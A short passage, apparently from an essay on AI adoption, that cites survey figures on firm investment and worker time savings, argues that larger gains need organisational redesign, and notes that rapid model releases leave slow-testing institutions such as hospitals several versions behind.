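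More recent figures suggest that AI use is growing. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) describes a survey of 750 executives in which more than half of firms had invested in AI. It also reports that American workers who use AI save about 6% of their time, or 2.5 hours a week. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

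These savings come mostly from giving existing workers a new tool. Larger gains may require a firm to reorganise. Another post in Buteau's digest warns that agents will reproduce a company's existing divisions and office politics unless managers redesign the way people work. Copying can speed up part of the reorganisation, because a firm that finds a good arrangement can use the same model to run it in every office. But managers still have to agree on the arrangement and change people's jobs.

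Frequent releases create a further problem for cautious institutions. If a developer releases a new version every two months, a hospital that takes a year to test a model will finish about six versions behind. It can then use the older model it has tested or start testing again.
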